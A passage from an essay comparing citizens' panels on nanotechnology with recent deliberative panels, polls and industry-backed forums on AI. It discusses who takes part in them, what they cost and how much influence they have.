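In 2018 Jones looked back over two decades of public engagement on nanotechnology in *Between promise, fear and disillusion*, published on Soft Machines. It describes extravagant early promises and equally dramatic fears, followed by some real achievements and a growing disillusion with technological progress as rich economies slowed. Nerlich picks out a dilemma in Jones's assessment: scientists have to explain why their research deserves money, and it is healthy for them to think about its effects, but the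 benefits they claim tend to become more and more exaggerated. This is especially awkward for upstream engagement, because when a technology has few uses yet, much of what a panel has to discuss is promises.

Nerlich adds that for all this engagement, general public awareness "never rose to the challenge, for good or for ill."

### Panels on AI

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and a co-author complained in The Conversation that AI policymakers were not repeating the public engagement carried out on nanotechnology. They noted that the White House was consulting company heads and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Organisers have since held a number of panels on AI, but with so many people already using chatbots, these came a little late to count as early engagement.

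Two recent European examples resemble NanoJury UK. An Irish patients' organisation, IPPOSI, convened 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and wanted AI always to work alongside humans. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss organisers also surveyed 734 residents, so readers can partly check whether the 40 were unusual. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes heavy use of AI alongside serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The organisers in both countries published the results as non-binding advice.

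A deliberative poll uses more people and measures their opinions more carefully. A sample chosen to represent the population answers a questionnaire, discusses the issue in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as those that screen job applicants. The lab compared participants with control groups, which the American nanotechnology forum had not done. This helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway, for example because of something in the news.

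The same lab works with AI companies. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. In an announcement by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said that such views could help companies develop products that respond to public opinion. More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026.

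The companies may well mean this, but they also chose what to ask about. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build the agents. Participants could answer them thoughtfully without discussing whether development should slow down, as most Americans tell pollsters it should. NanoJury UK's backers had interests too, but they included Greenpeace as well as nanotechnology researchers, and they let the jurors choose their first subject.

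In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3. The exercise was closer to an elaborate poll than to a jury, because participants voted online and did not deliberate.

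### Do people want to take part?

People generally like the idea of having more say. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Far fewer will give up several weekends for it. When Climate Assembly UK, a panel set up by committees of the British Parliament, wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, 1,748 people volunteered:

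1,748 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 5.8%.

Organisers can still select volunteers who match the population by age, sex and education, but, like pollsters, they cannot match it by willingness to take part. The American forum shows how much a panel can differ from the population when its volunteers are unrepresentative. Paying participants helps, as does not telling them the subject in advance. Two of the British nanotechnology projects withheld the subject, and their participants were somewhat more sceptical of nanotechnology than the science enthusiasts who came to public lectures on it.

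In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues asked how much of the public debate about AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values. Respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to values. Americans apparently want ordinary people's values to have a large share of the debate without replacing expert knowledge. Citizens' panels suit this preference fairly well, since the jurors in Halifax could add little to what was known about nanoparticles but had a lot to say about who should benefit from them.

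Taking part in a panel may not relieve people's sense of powerlessness about AI, though. The American panellists were less confident in their political influence afterwards. People who spend a month on a problem and then hear nothing back may conclude that their views count for little.

### Better advice or a wider conversation?

Panels have done reasonably well as a source of advice. Participants learned difficult material and usually reached moderate conclusions. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who evaluated NanoJury UK, called it a successful first step and thought its balanced recommendations should reassure scientists and businesses that public engagement need not bring out only fears. Gavelin and colleagues found the views from all six British projects strikingly similar, despite their different methods. This suggests that the results did not depend much on who took part. It also means that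 the government probably learned little from the sixth project that it could not have learned from the first two.

Panels have done much less to widen public conversation, and their cost is one reason. NanoJury UK cost about £2,800 per juror. At that price, putting just 1% of Britain's 60 million people through the same process would have cost £1.7 billion:

600,000 × £2,800 ≈ £1.7 billion.

A cheaper project called Small Talk reached more than 1,200 people for £49,900, or about £42 each, not counting what event hosts spent. But many events were lectures followed by questions, most of the audience already liked science, and scientists who attended found the debates superficial.

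Newspapers could report a panel's discussion to the wider public, but they have seldom wanted to. The Guardian sponsored NanoJury UK and ran what Jones called a "perfunctory" piece, the only coverage in the national press. The sixteen jurors had calmly asked for better labels, and Jones suspected that a more hostile verdict would have got more coverage. The jurors did more to spread what they had learned, though on a small scale. One man's daughter was able to tell her surprised teacher all about nanotechnology.

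Lorenzet suggested that organisers could attract more people by talking less about risk and more about work, daily life and art. That might have helped with nanotechnology, which worried few people. But many people already worry about AI, and an event that avoided discussing risk would look evasive.

Some people complain that panels are too small, but defenders point out that a jury of 16 can still come up with an argument or an objection that officials had missed. It is too small to estimate what share of the country supports a policy, but where that matters, a deliberative poll can include several hundred people. Some critics also think that a minister should answer to Parliament and not to a few people on a jury. This would be a strong objection if panels made decisions, but so far they have only given advice.

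A harder criticism to answer is that governments and companies can ignore citizens' panels, or use them to make a decision they have already taken look legitimate. Gavelin and colleagues reply that people define influence too narrowly. Nearly half the scientists they interviewed were surprised by how much the public could contribute, and a scientist who has changed their mind about that may work differently for years. This is plausible, but almost any meeting changes somebody's attitude, so this standard makes the method very hard to fault. Their practical suggestions are better: they wanted officials to take part from the beginning, and institutions to say within a reasonable time which recommendations they would adopt and why. Jack Stilgoe, who helped to run one of the British projects, later wrote *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014) with Lock and Wilsdon. It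 describes public engagement as a necessary but insufficient part of opening up science and its governance.

A panel can be part of a national debate when a public vote follows, as happened in Ireland. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The Irish had been arguing about abortion for decades before the assembly met, but people knew they might get to vote on the issue, which gave them a reason to follow the assembly.

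In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a Citizens' Assembly on AI and other digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. She thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful systems (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026).

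An independent assembly would prevent companies from choosing the questions, as they did in the forum on AI agents. But nobody would have to respond to it, which was the main weakness of the nanotechnology panels. The Irish government would respond to an Irish assembly, but Ireland can do little about how fast American and Chinese companies build more powerful AI.
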